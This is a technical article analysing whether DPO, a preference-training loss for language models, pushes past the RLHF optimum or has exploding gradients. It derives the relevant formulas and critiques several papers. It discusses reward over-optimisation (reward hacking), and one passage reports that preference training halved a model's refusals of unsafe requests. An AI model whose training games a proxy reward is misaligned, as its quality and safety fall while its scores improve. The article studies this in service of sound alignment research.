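# Reward hacking and gradient explosion in DPO and related preference losses

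## What does the RLHF objective ask for, and how does DPO turn it into a loss?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human choices between pairs of responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the leading way to make a language model follow human preferences. RLHF trains a second model to score responses, then runs reinforcement learning against those scores. DPO drops both steps and trains the language model directly with one loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that people didn't find data and settings that worked until about autumn 2023, after which models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made the method popular.

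Critics have since claimed that DPO leads to reward hacking and exploding gradients. Reward hacking means that training raises a proxy score for quality while quality itself stalls or falls. The gradient determines the direction and size of each update to the model's parameters, so training becomes unstable if the gradient grows without limit. Judging either claim requires knowing what DPO should produce, which depends on the objective it shares with RLHF.

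### Preference pairs and rewards

For any prompt, a language model gives every possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). Seen this way, the model is called a policy. Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers through supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference model, and the policy starts out identical to it.

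Each example in the data consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a person preferred. People find it easier to compare responses than to score them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, observes that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may still choose confidently between two answers. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, one of those used in the original DPO experiments, contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in a labeled pair of responses.

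To get from choices to numbers, RLHF assumes that every response y has a reward r(y), and that the difference between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one response to the other. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred with probability 1/2. The model simplifies human preferences by treating all disagreement between people as noise around a single scale of quality.

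Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their rewards are ln 4 (about 1.386), 0 and 0. People then prefer A to B with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. They prefer A to C just as often, and split evenly between B and C.

### The objective and its optimum

A policy that maximised reward alone would always answer A. With three responses and a known reward that might be fine. In practice the reward is an estimate from a limited set of comparisons, and it is trustworthy only for responses resembling the ones people compared. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

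KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The sum runs over all responses, π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. For one prompt, the RLHF objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and training maximises its average over prompts. The constant β sets the price of departure. With β = 1, three policies for the example compare as follows.

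| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Optimum | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.109 | 0.193 | 0.916 |

Always answering A is no better, by this measure, than leaving the model alone, because the penalty cancels the whole gain in reward.

The third row comes from a short derivation. Writing the penalty out and collecting both terms under one logarithm gives

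J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln{π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)]}

This is almost a KL divergence. The one obstacle is that the weights π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and divide each weight by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now π* is a proper probability distribution, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, the second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π*. So π* is the only optimum. It is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), normalised. In the example, the weights are 0.5 × 4 = 2, 0.4 and 0.1, so Z = 2.5, and dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04.

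The optimal policy retains much of the reference model's behavior. B and C have equal rewards, so their probabilities stay in the reference model's ratio of four to one. B still has a probability of 16%, even though A is clearly better. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, however high the reward.

B's probability at the optimum depends heavily on β. At β = 2, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are roughly 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07; at β = 0.5, they are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At β = 0.1, the weight on A grows by a factor of 4¹⁰, over a million, and B and C together keep about one part in a million. With a small β and rewards on this scale, the exact optimum is nearly deterministic, so a nearly deterministic policy does not by itself prove that training has overshot.

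For a pair of responses the constant Z drops out. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the result in terms of log-odds:

ln[π*(A)/π*(B)] = ln[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)]/β

In the example the odds of A against B go from 1.25 to 5, a fourfold rise, which is ln 4 on the log scale. That change in log-odds is the log-ratio gap, h. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l,

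h = ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

At the RLHF optimum, h equals the reward difference divided by β. For any finite reward difference, that is a finite number.

### Turning the formula round

Computing π* directly is infeasible for a real language model because Z is a sum over every possible response and the true reward is unknown. RLHF instead fits a reward model to the preference pairs, then adjusts the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses and scores them.

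Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Any policy has one, even if nobody trained a reward model, because computing it takes only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to a response. In the example, the implicit reward is ln 1.6, or 0.470, for A and ln 0.4, or −0.916, for B. Both fall short of the true reward by the same amount, β ln Z = 0.916, so the difference between them is still 1.386.

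The difference is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Substituting the expression for r(y) into it gives

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β ln[π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β ln[π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)])

The term β ln Z appears once for each response, with opposite signs, and cancels because Z depends on the prompt, which both responses share, and not on the response. For A and B, the formula gives σ(0.470 + 0.916) = 0.8, the correct preference rate, without requiring Z.

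Rafailov and colleagues prove that nothing useful is lost when Z drops out. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. They also prove that, if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, any reward function can be written as the implicit reward of some policy, up to such a shift.

The last step replaces the unknown optimum π* with the policy in training, and picks the parameters that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Call β times the log-ratio gap the margin, X = βh. The DPO loss for one pair is then

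L = −ln σ(X)

and training minimises its average over the dataset. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so X = 0 and the loss on every pair is ln 2, about 0.693. At the optimum of the example, where X = ln 4 for A over B, the loss is 0.223 on a label that favours A and 1.609 on a label that favours B.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) distinguish two versions of the loss. The population loss averages over all the labels people would give, so in the example it weights the two labels 0.8 and 0.2. The one-label loss uses a single recorded choice for each pair, which is what preference datasets commonly contain. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the derivation guarantees that the population loss and the RLHF objective have the same optimal policy. The proof does not extend to the one-label loss.

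### The gradient and its weight

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is

dL/dX = −[1 − σ(X)] = −σ(−X)

The slope is always negative, so a step that reduces the loss on a pair raises its margin. The size of the slope, σ(−X), is the probability of the opposite label under the policy's current implicit rewards. Lambert describes this weight as "how wrong" the model is. The weight is 0.8 at X = −ln 4, where the implicit rewards rank the pair backwards. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.2 at X = ln 4, and about 0.007 at X = 5. It shrinks as the margin grows but stays above zero at every finite margin.

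In terms of the model's parameters the gradient is

∇L = −β σ(−X) [∇ ln π(y_w) − ∇ ln π(y_l)]

The two terms in the bracket push the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, and the weight scales both equally. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* also tests how well DPO serves the RLHF objective when the true reward is known. GPT-2-large completed movie reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, and β ranged from 0.05 to 5. At every level of KL divergence, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. This is good evidence that DPO trades reward against divergence efficiently. It is weaker evidence on whether a run with a given β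 stops at the optimum for that β, which several later criticisms concern. The classifier's ranking also decided every label, so the data had none of the disagreement that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The dialogue experiment showed a slight drop in performance late in training, and the paper leaves open whether this was reward over-optimisation.

### The general form of a margin loss

Nothing in the algebra forces the choice of −ln σ. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat DPO as one member of a family in which the loss on a pair is any suitable function of the margin:

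L = f(X)

They take f to be convex, with a negative slope at X = 0, so that training which starts at the reference model moves the margin in the right direction. Setting f(X) = −ln σ(X) gives DPO, while a squared or a hinge function gives the rival methods IPO and SLiC. The gradient for any member is

∇L = β f′(X) [∇ ln π(y_w) − ∇ ln π(y_l)]

Every loss in the family has the same bracket, and only the slope f′(X) differs. We can therefore compare two of these losses on a pair by how steep each is at a given margin and where, if anywhere, its slope reaches zero. A loss's target margin is the margin at which the loss is lowest. For the DPO loss on a single label, the target margin is infinite.

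Tang and colleagues show that, for every f in the family, the policy that minimises f(X) is the KL-regularised RLHF optimum for the reward function that minimises the same f on the same data. With DPO's logistic f, that reward is the true one up to a constant, provided that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the loss is the population loss. With another f, the policy may be optimal for a different reward.

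The family is also limited because f depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. The loss can therefore decrease while the probabilities of both responses fall, provided the rejected one falls faster.

### The charges against DPO

Azar and colleagues argue that the KL penalty weakens as labels become more one-sided. Even if people prefer a response only 80% of the time, the few recorded labels may all favour it, and the best policy on those data then gives the other response zero probability at any β. Tan (2025), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, objects that the RLHF optimum lies at a finite margin while the DPO loss favours an infinite one. Tan adds that the gradient can become extremely large as the rejected response's probability nears zero, causing instability and reward hacking. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, also derive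 a gradient that grows without bound, and argue that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected responses while probability spreads to responses outside the data. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the probability of preferred responses falls while the loss improves. In one of their experiments, preference training meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, report that DPO over-optimises even without a separate reward model, and that quality often declines before the first pass through the data is complete. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO is not equivalent to RLHF when the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly, because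 a policy can then lower its DPO loss and still prefer the response that people rejected.

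## Does the DPO loss push past the optimum of the RLHF objective?

Tan objects that the DPO loss on a pair always decreases as the margin grows, even though the margin at the RLHF optimum is finite. On this view, the loss contradicts its own derivation unless the reward difference is infinite. Tan's alternative loss, SPO, has a fixed finite target.

Tan's objection is correct for the one-label loss but not for the population loss, which is the one used in the proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum.

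### One pair, with many labels or with one

In the running example, 80% of people prefer A to B. The population loss at margin X is

L(X) = −0.8 ln σ(X) − 0.2 ln σ(−X)

The second term comes from the people who prefer B. It rises with the margin, which keeps the margin from growing without limit. The slope of the whole expression is σ(X) − 0.8, which is zero at X = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4. With β = 1, the log-ratio gap is also ln 4, the same as at the RLHF optimum. For any other agreement rate p, the minimum is at X = ln[p/(1 − p)], which is the reward difference under the Bradley–Terry model.

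If the dataset has one label for this pair, and that label favours A, the second term is missing.

| Margin X | Loss on one label for A | Population loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.527 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.649 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.007 |

A policy with a margin of 5 has almost no loss on the recorded label, yet it predicts people's choices worse than the untrained model does. If the label came from someone who prefers B, the loss pushes the margin towards minus infinity instead.

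Logistic regression has the same problem when some combination of the inputs separates the two classes perfectly. Scaling up all the coefficients then always improves the fit, so no finite best fit exists. A pair with one label is always separable in this sense, and a pair with several labels is separable whenever they are unanimous. If 80% of raters would prefer the same response, three independent labels are unanimous 52% of the time and five 33% of the time. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, observe that the vast majority of preference datasets either used a single rater or published only the aggregated choice.

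The DPO loss can still have a finite minimum if labels elsewhere in the data conflict. Suppose each pair among three responses is compared once, and the labels form a cycle: the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The three margins must add up to zero, so the total loss is lowest when all of them are zero. A language model also shares its parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can limit the margins too. How much they do so in a large model is an empirical question. The optimal margins are certain to be infinite only when the model can fit every label at once.

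Plain gradient descent also approaches an infinite target slowly. If every response has its own adjustable score and the steps are small, the time needed to reach a margin of X is proportional to X + exp(X) − 1. This is about 4.4 for a margin of ln 4, 152 for a margin of 5 and 22,000 for a margin of 10. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale small gradients, can reach these margins much sooner.

### Why β does not hold the policy back

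One might expect the KL penalty to prevent this. Azar and colleagues explain why it can't. In the optimal policy, β only divides the reward difference, so the log-ratio gap is

h = ln[p/(1 − p)] / β

At p = 0.8, raising β from 1 to 10 cuts the gap from 1.386 to 0.139. At p = 1 the numerator is infinite, so the gap is infinite for any finite β. The numerator also rises steeply as p approaches 1. Going from 99% to 99.9% agreement adds 2.3 to it, more than going from 50% to 80%. The RLHF optimum is itself extreme when people really do agree that strongly, but if the agreement comes from having a single label, the policy becomes extreme for no good reason.

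Azar and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with three responses and one label per pair, where one response won both its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had settled on always giving the winner, at every penalty weight they tried. By the same reasoning, the probability of a response that loses every comparison goes to zero. They expect this to be common in real data, where many responses appear only once. IPO, the loss they propose instead, keeps the target finite on such labels.

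Ordinary RLHF trains its reward model with the same logistic loss, so the best-fitting rewards on the same data are also infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this problem because practitioners regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. If the reward difference stops at 3 and β = 1, the second stage can raise the odds of A against B by a factor of e³, about 20, and further optimisation of the objective would not raise them beyond that. DPO has no separate reward model that could stay underfitted while the policy continues to train. The explanation is plausible, but their experiments compare DPO with IPO and do not test it on an RLHF reward model.

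In an appendix, Azar and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises the DPO loss is the RLHF optimum for the reward function that best fits the same preferences, provided a finite best fit exists. With one label per pair, no finite best fit exists, and DPO's margin goes to infinity along with the fitted reward difference. So DPO overshoots the optimum for the true reward because the reward is estimated from too few labels.

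### Optima that hardly ever give the preferred response

Even with an infinite gap between A and B, the policy may not answer A. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. They prove that a policy reaches the lowest possible DPO loss whenever it assigns zero probability to every rejected response and nonzero probability to every preferred one. The rest of the probability can go anywhere, including to responses that never appear in the data.

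With a single label preferring A to B, a policy that gives A a probability of 0.001, B a probability of one in a billion, and C nearly all the rest has a loss of about 0.000001. The RLHF optimum, which answers A 80% of the time, has a loss of 0.223 on the same label. The first policy would not minimize the population loss, because its population loss is about 2.7 and the minimum is 0.5.

But even the population loss determines the whole policy only if the comparisons for a prompt link all its responses, directly or through other responses. If nobody ever compares C with anything, the loss fixes only the ratio of A to B, at five to one. Probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 for A, B and C then give the same loss as 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04. A language model has so many possible responses that the comparisons never link them all.

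Fisch and colleagues add that β can slow the approach to such a solution but "cannot alter the final destination". They consider their setting closer to practice than it looks, since datasets often have one annotation per pair and models have billions of parameters. Still, the theorem only describes the policies with the lowest loss, not which of them training will reach from a given reference model. As a remedy, Fisch and colleagues propose reward distillation, which trains the policy to match the finite reward differences of a separate reward model.

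### Early stopping and label smoothing

Developers can try to keep the margins from getting too large by measuring the DPO loss on held-out pairs and stopping training when it begins to rise. Even if each held-out pair has only one label, the average loss over these pairs estimates the population loss, because some of the labels come from people who disagree with the majority. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, for five passes over Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, the validation loss reached a minimum and then rose as training continued.

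However, a stopping point applies to every pair at once, and the right margin differs from pair to pair. The right margin between B and C is zero because people split evenly between them. If the two pairs had separate parameters and one label each, their margins would grow at the same speed. When the margin of A over B reached ln 4, the margin between B and C would also be ln 4, in favour of whichever response was labelled as preferred. A strong preference and an even split can produce the same single label, so the model can learn the difference only by generalising from similar pairs.

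Fisch and colleagues studied a simplified model that scores a response by its word counts, ignoring word order. They found that the preferred response loses probability faster when it closely resembles the rejected one. Stopping training early enough to protect those pairs leaves pairs with less similar responses underfitted.

Label smoothing changes the loss instead. It treats each recorded label as if a fraction ε of people had chosen the other response:

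L(X) = −(1 − ε) ln σ(X) − ε ln σ(−X)

This is the population loss for a pair with agreement 1 − ε. Its slope is σ(X) − (1 − ε), so the minimum lies at

X = ln[(1 − ε)/ε]

The target margin is 4.6 for ε = 0.01, 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 1.386 for ε = 0.2. Past the target, the slope of the loss is positive, so further training brings the margin back down. The target log-ratio gap is the target margin divided by the KL weight β, so β matters again.

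Smoothing guarantees a finite target, but not necessarily the RLHF target. With ε = 0.2, it gives exactly the right target for A and B, but only because ε happens to equal the share of people who prefer B. It gives B and C the same target, which should be zero, and its target for a pair with 99% agreement is too low. Smoothing also introduces an error when the data do contain many labels per pair. With ε = 0.1 and the true 80:20 split, the smoothed agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the margin settles at 1.05 instead of 1.386.

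### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

The equality between DPO and RLHF also assumes that the policy can take any form, including the optimal one. A real network may not be able to, because it has a limited number of parameters. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) study what happens when this assumption fails but preference data are unlimited.

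The example has three responses and a uniform reference model. The first two responses are equally good, with reward r, and the third has reward zero. The policy has effectively one adjustable number, t, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(t), exp(−t) and 1. The ideal policy would raise the probabilities of both the first and second responses, but this policy can raise only one at a time.

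People prefer the first response to the third, which favours a positive t, and they prefer the second to the third equally often, which favours a negative t. These effects cancel in the DPO loss, so the population loss is lowest at t = 0 and DPO leaves the reference model unchanged at every β. RLHF maximises the objective directly, and when β is below r/3 it can do better by shifting probability towards one of the good responses. With r = 1 and β = 0.1, the objective is 0.667 for the uniform policy that DPO keeps, about 0.890 for the best policy of this form, and 0.959 for the best unrestricted policy. In this example, DPO falls short of the optimum rather than pushing past it.

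Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) object in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that this example is unusually symmetric, and show that DPO can leave the same kind of policy with less expected reward than the reference model. They give the three responses rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and suppose that nearly all comparisons are between the first and the third. DPO then fits that one comparison by raising t, which makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely. With β = 1, its probability falls from 0.333 to about 0.090, and the expected reward drops from 2 to about 1.85. Even unlimited labels don't help, because the result depends on which pairs people compared most often. Two-stage RLHF with the correct reward can't end up below the reference model's expected reward. The reference model's KL penalty is zero, so any policy that scores higher on the objective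 must have at least as much expected reward.

Shi and colleagues also prove that if the policy can represent the optimum but the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO finds the optimum while RLHF may not. If the policy and reward model have the same limitations, the two methods produce the same policy. They tested the two cases where only one model is limited, using GPT-2-large and an online version of DPO that collects preferences on new responses during training. RLHF did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF a perfect reward model. DPO did better when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model was mostly frozen.

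These models are small and deliberately handicapped, so results from them show the direction of the effect but not its size in ordinary training. Shi and colleagues give a reason to expect the policy to be the weaker of the two models. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas a policy has to predict at every token how the rest of the response is likely to turn out. They show, in a two-token example where only k of d features affect the reward, that the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to (k log d)/n, where n is the number of samples, while DPO's is at least proportional to d/n. If k is small, DPO needs far more data even though both models can represent the truth.

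### When the reference model favours the rejected response

Yang and colleagues locate the failure in the reference model. Their Theorem 3.5 asserts that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if, for every pair in the data,

ln[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] > −[r(y_w) − r(y_l)]/β

The RLHF optimum gives the preferred response the higher probability only if the reward difference is large enough. They report that 45.5% of pairs violate this condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1.

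The running example violates it if the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, with the same rewards as before and β = 1. The odds of A against B start at 1 to 8. The RLHF optimum multiplies them by four, to 1 to 2, and gives probabilities of about 0.31, 0.62 and 0.08. B is still more likely than A, although 80% of people prefer A. The population DPO loss has its minimum at a margin of ln 4, which also multiplies the odds by four, so the two methods agree exactly, although according to the theorem they should diverge here.

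The discrepancy arises because the proof uses a different loss in each direction. To show that the condition is sufficient, Yang and colleagues argue that the RLHF optimum reproduces the true preference probabilities and therefore maximises the likelihood. That holds for the population loss, but the loss on a single label for A has a slope of −0.2 at the RLHF optimum, so the optimum does not minimise that loss.

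The proof that the condition is necessary starts from the RLHF optimum and shifts a little probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, which lowers the DPO loss for a single label. But raising the margin from 1.386 to 2, for example, cuts that loss from 0.223 to 0.127 while raising the population loss from 0.500 to 0.527. This step also never uses the assumption that the reference model ranks the pair wrongly, so it works just as well with a reference model that ranks every pair correctly.

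With one loss used throughout, the condition drops out. Under the population loss the methods share an optimum whether or not the condition holds, and under the one-label loss they differ in both cases. Azar and colleagues' Proposition 1 supports this reading: it establishes the shared optimum under the Bradley–Terry model, with no requirement that the reference model rank pairs correctly. Chen and colleagues derive the same result in another form. For any reference model, if a proportion α of people prefer y_w, perfect optimisation of either objective gives

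π*(y_w)/π*(y_l) = [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] × [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β)

Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the optimum favours, and that RLHF would also favour the rejected response in these cases. The contrast they still draw between DPO and RLHF depends on placing DPO's optimum at infinity, which raises the one-label problem again.

They are still right to warn that a policy can lower its DPO loss while favouring the rejected response, but this applies to RLHF too. In one experiment they made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses, then trained from it with DPO and with CPO, a variant that adds an extra margin. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, DPO's length-controlled win rate was 15% to 17%, against 24% to 28% for CPO. This is evidence that an extra margin helps when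 the starting model is poor. The experiment had no RLHF run from the same starting models, so it can't show that DPO and RLHF differ there.

### How often DPO corrects a wrong ranking

Chen and colleagues measured how often a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, which they call ranking accuracy. They prove that the loss on a pair must fall to a certain level before the ranking is right. If the reference model favours the rejected response by c on the log scale, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once

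loss ≤ −ln σ(βc)

A small ranking error is easy to correct because, with β = 0.1 and c = 1, the loss only has to fall from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.644. In Yang and colleagues' data, the reference model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 46.7, and correcting an error of that size (c = 46.7) requires the loss to fall to 0.009. That loss corresponds to a margin of 4.67, which the RLHF optimum reaches only if more than 99% of people prefer the response. If 80% prefer it, flipping the ranking would push past the optimum.

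Differences in response length probably explain part of that spread. Longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, and Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses are usually longer. A reference model can therefore assign a higher probability to the rejected response just because it is shorter.

In practice, DPO changes few rankings. At its lowest validation loss in the Pythia run, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from widening margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Among released models, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tülu-2-DPO-7B each ranked 42% of pairs correctly on the AlpacaFarm validation data, or 54% and 53% after adjusting for length. Chen and colleagues calculate that perfect optimisation would have reached at least 90% without the adjustment, even at the least favourable β they considered.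 By this measure, DPO in practice stops well short of the RLHF optimum on many pairs, even though its loss on any single label keeps falling however large the margin gets.

The size of that shortfall is less certain. When all the raters of a pair agreed, the calculation treated the preference as nearly certain, with a probability just below 1. That probability requires a very large margin, so the calculated ceiling is probably too high.

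## Does DPO's gradient explode when the rejected response becomes unlikely?

DPO's gradient with respect to the model's parameters contains no factor that goes to infinity as the rejected response's probability goes to zero. Tan and Yan et al. both argue that DPO becomes unstable once training has made the rejected response very unlikely. Their derivative is correct, but they take it with respect to the response's probability, which training never adjusts directly.

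### The gradient with respect to probability

Hold the probability of the preferred response fixed, and collect everything else that stays constant into one number:

K = {π_ref(y_w) / [π(y_w) π_ref(y_l)]}^β

The DPO loss on the pair is then

L = ln[1 + K π(y_l)^β]

and its derivative is

dL/dπ(y_l) = βK π(y_l)^(β−1) / [1 + K π(y_l)^β] = β σ(−X) / π(y_l)

When π(y_l) is tiny, the denominator in the middle expression is close to 1, and the gradient is proportional to π(y_l)^(β−1). For β below 1, the exponent is negative, so the gradient goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero. At β = 1 the gradient approaches K, and above 1 it goes to zero. With the usual default of β = 0.1, the gradient therefore diverges.

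In the last expression, the weight σ(−X) shrinks as the model learns the pair, while 1/π(y_l) grows. At β = 0.1, the weight eventually shrinks only tenfold for every ten orders of magnitude that π(y_l) falls, so the growth in 1/π(y_l) far outweighs it. Tan argues from this form of the gradient, although the gradient of Tan's own SPO also diverges for β below 1.

### Three corollaries and a toy model

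Yan and colleagues use this derivative to build a wider account of DPO's failures. They describe three "3D-properties": a drastic drop in the likelihood of rejected responses, degradation into merely suppressing those responses, and dispersion of probability onto responses outside the data. They offer a corollary to explain each.

The drastic drop rests on the ratio of the two gradients:

[dL/dπ(y_l)] / [dL/dπ(y_w)] = −π(y_w)/π(y_l)

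Once the preferred response becomes more likely than the rejected one, the gradient is larger on the rejected response, and they infer that its likelihood falls faster. For degradation, they take the limit as π(y_l) goes to zero, where the gradient on the preferred response vanishes and the gradient on the rejected one goes to infinity. They conclude that DPO can then no longer steer the preferred response. Their argument for dispersion also assumes that the two responses share many tokens. In that case, the preferred response's likelihood is likely to fall along with the rejected one's, and the lost probability has to go to other responses.

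The paper illustrates this with a toy model that has four prompts and ten possible responses. Each prompt has one best response among the first four. The next four serve as rejected responses, and the last two never appear in the data. A small three-layer network takes the prompt and outputs a probability for each response. Before DPO, the network is trained to give each of the first eight responses a probability of about 0.12.

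Over 500 epochs of DPO, the preferred responses first gain probability and the rejected ones lose it. Later the preferred responses lose probability too, and the unseen ones gain it. The gradient curves match the corollaries. As the rejected probabilities approach zero, the gradient with respect to them rises sharply, while the gradient with respect to the preferred probabilities shrinks. Yan and colleagues say the toy model amplifies effects that are weaker in real language models, partly because it trains on the same pairs many more times.

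### The same gradient in other coordinates

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the rejected response a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Training lowers the policy's probability for that response to 10⁻²⁰ and leaves its probability for the preferred response unchanged.

| | Start of training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rejected response | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Margin X | 0 | 2.30 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.095 |
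| Weight σ(−X) | 0.5 | 0.091 |
| Gradient with respect to probability | 5 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gradient with respect to log-probability | 0.05 | 0.009 |

The gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability grows by a factor of almost two billion, while the gradient with respect to its log-probability shrinks to less than a fifth of its starting value. Both are gradients of the same loss at the same point. The probability gradient is so large because it measures the change in loss per unit of probability, and the rejected response has a probability of only 10⁻²⁰. Even if that probability fell to zero, the loss would drop by only another 0.095.

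To change coordinates, multiply by π(y_l):

dL/d ln π(y_l) = π(y_l) × dL/dπ(y_l) = β σ(−X)

The factor 1/π(y_l) is gone. Because σ(−X) is always below 1, this gradient never exceeds β.

The gradient with respect to the model's logits is also bounded. Logits are the scores that the last layer of a language model gives to every possible next token, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If a token has probability p, the derivative of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), and the factor of p cancels the 1/p that comes from differentiating ln p. The derivative of ln p is therefore 1 − p for the token's own logit and −p_k for the logit of any other token k. These lie between −1 and 1, so a rejected token contributes at most β in magnitude to the gradient on any logit.

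If both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, the −p_k terms cancel. The gradient is then −βσ(−X) on the preferred token's logit, +βσ(−X) on the rejected token's, and zero on the others. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for β = 1 under simplifying assumptions about the network. In that theorem, DPO changes the scores of the two responses by equal and opposite amounts, which shrink as the model assigns a higher probability to the preference label.

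If each prompt in the toy model had its own independent logits, the preferred response's logit could only rise, the rejected ones could only fall, and the unseen ones would not change, so the preferred response's probability would never decline. Its decline in the toy model must therefore come from weights that the network shares across prompts and responses, not from an exploding gradient on π(y_l).

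In an appendix, Yan and colleagues derive the gradients with respect to the logits. They find the same scale for both responses and concede that DPO may cause no numerical instability at a single token, but they maintain that instability returns once tokens combine into a response. However, the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token receives the same weight βσ(−X), and 1/π(y_l) does not reappear. In their own formula, the factor common to all the tokens is proportional to π(y_l)^β, which goes to zero as π(y_l) does.

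### Why parameter updates follow the log-probability

An optimiser changes the model's parameters, and the gradient it needs follows from the chain rule. The gradient of a probability with respect to the parameters is

∇π(y_l) = π(y_l) ∇ ln π(y_l)

Multiplying this by βσ(−X)/π(y_l) cancels π(y_l) exactly. Adding the term for the preferred response gives DPO's parameter gradient, which is the difference between the two log-probability gradients, weighted by βσ(−X).

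*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives how one small step of gradient descent changes each response's probability. The change is proportional to the probability itself, so for a response at 10⁻²⁰ it includes a factor of 10⁻²⁰, which offsets the enormous slope.

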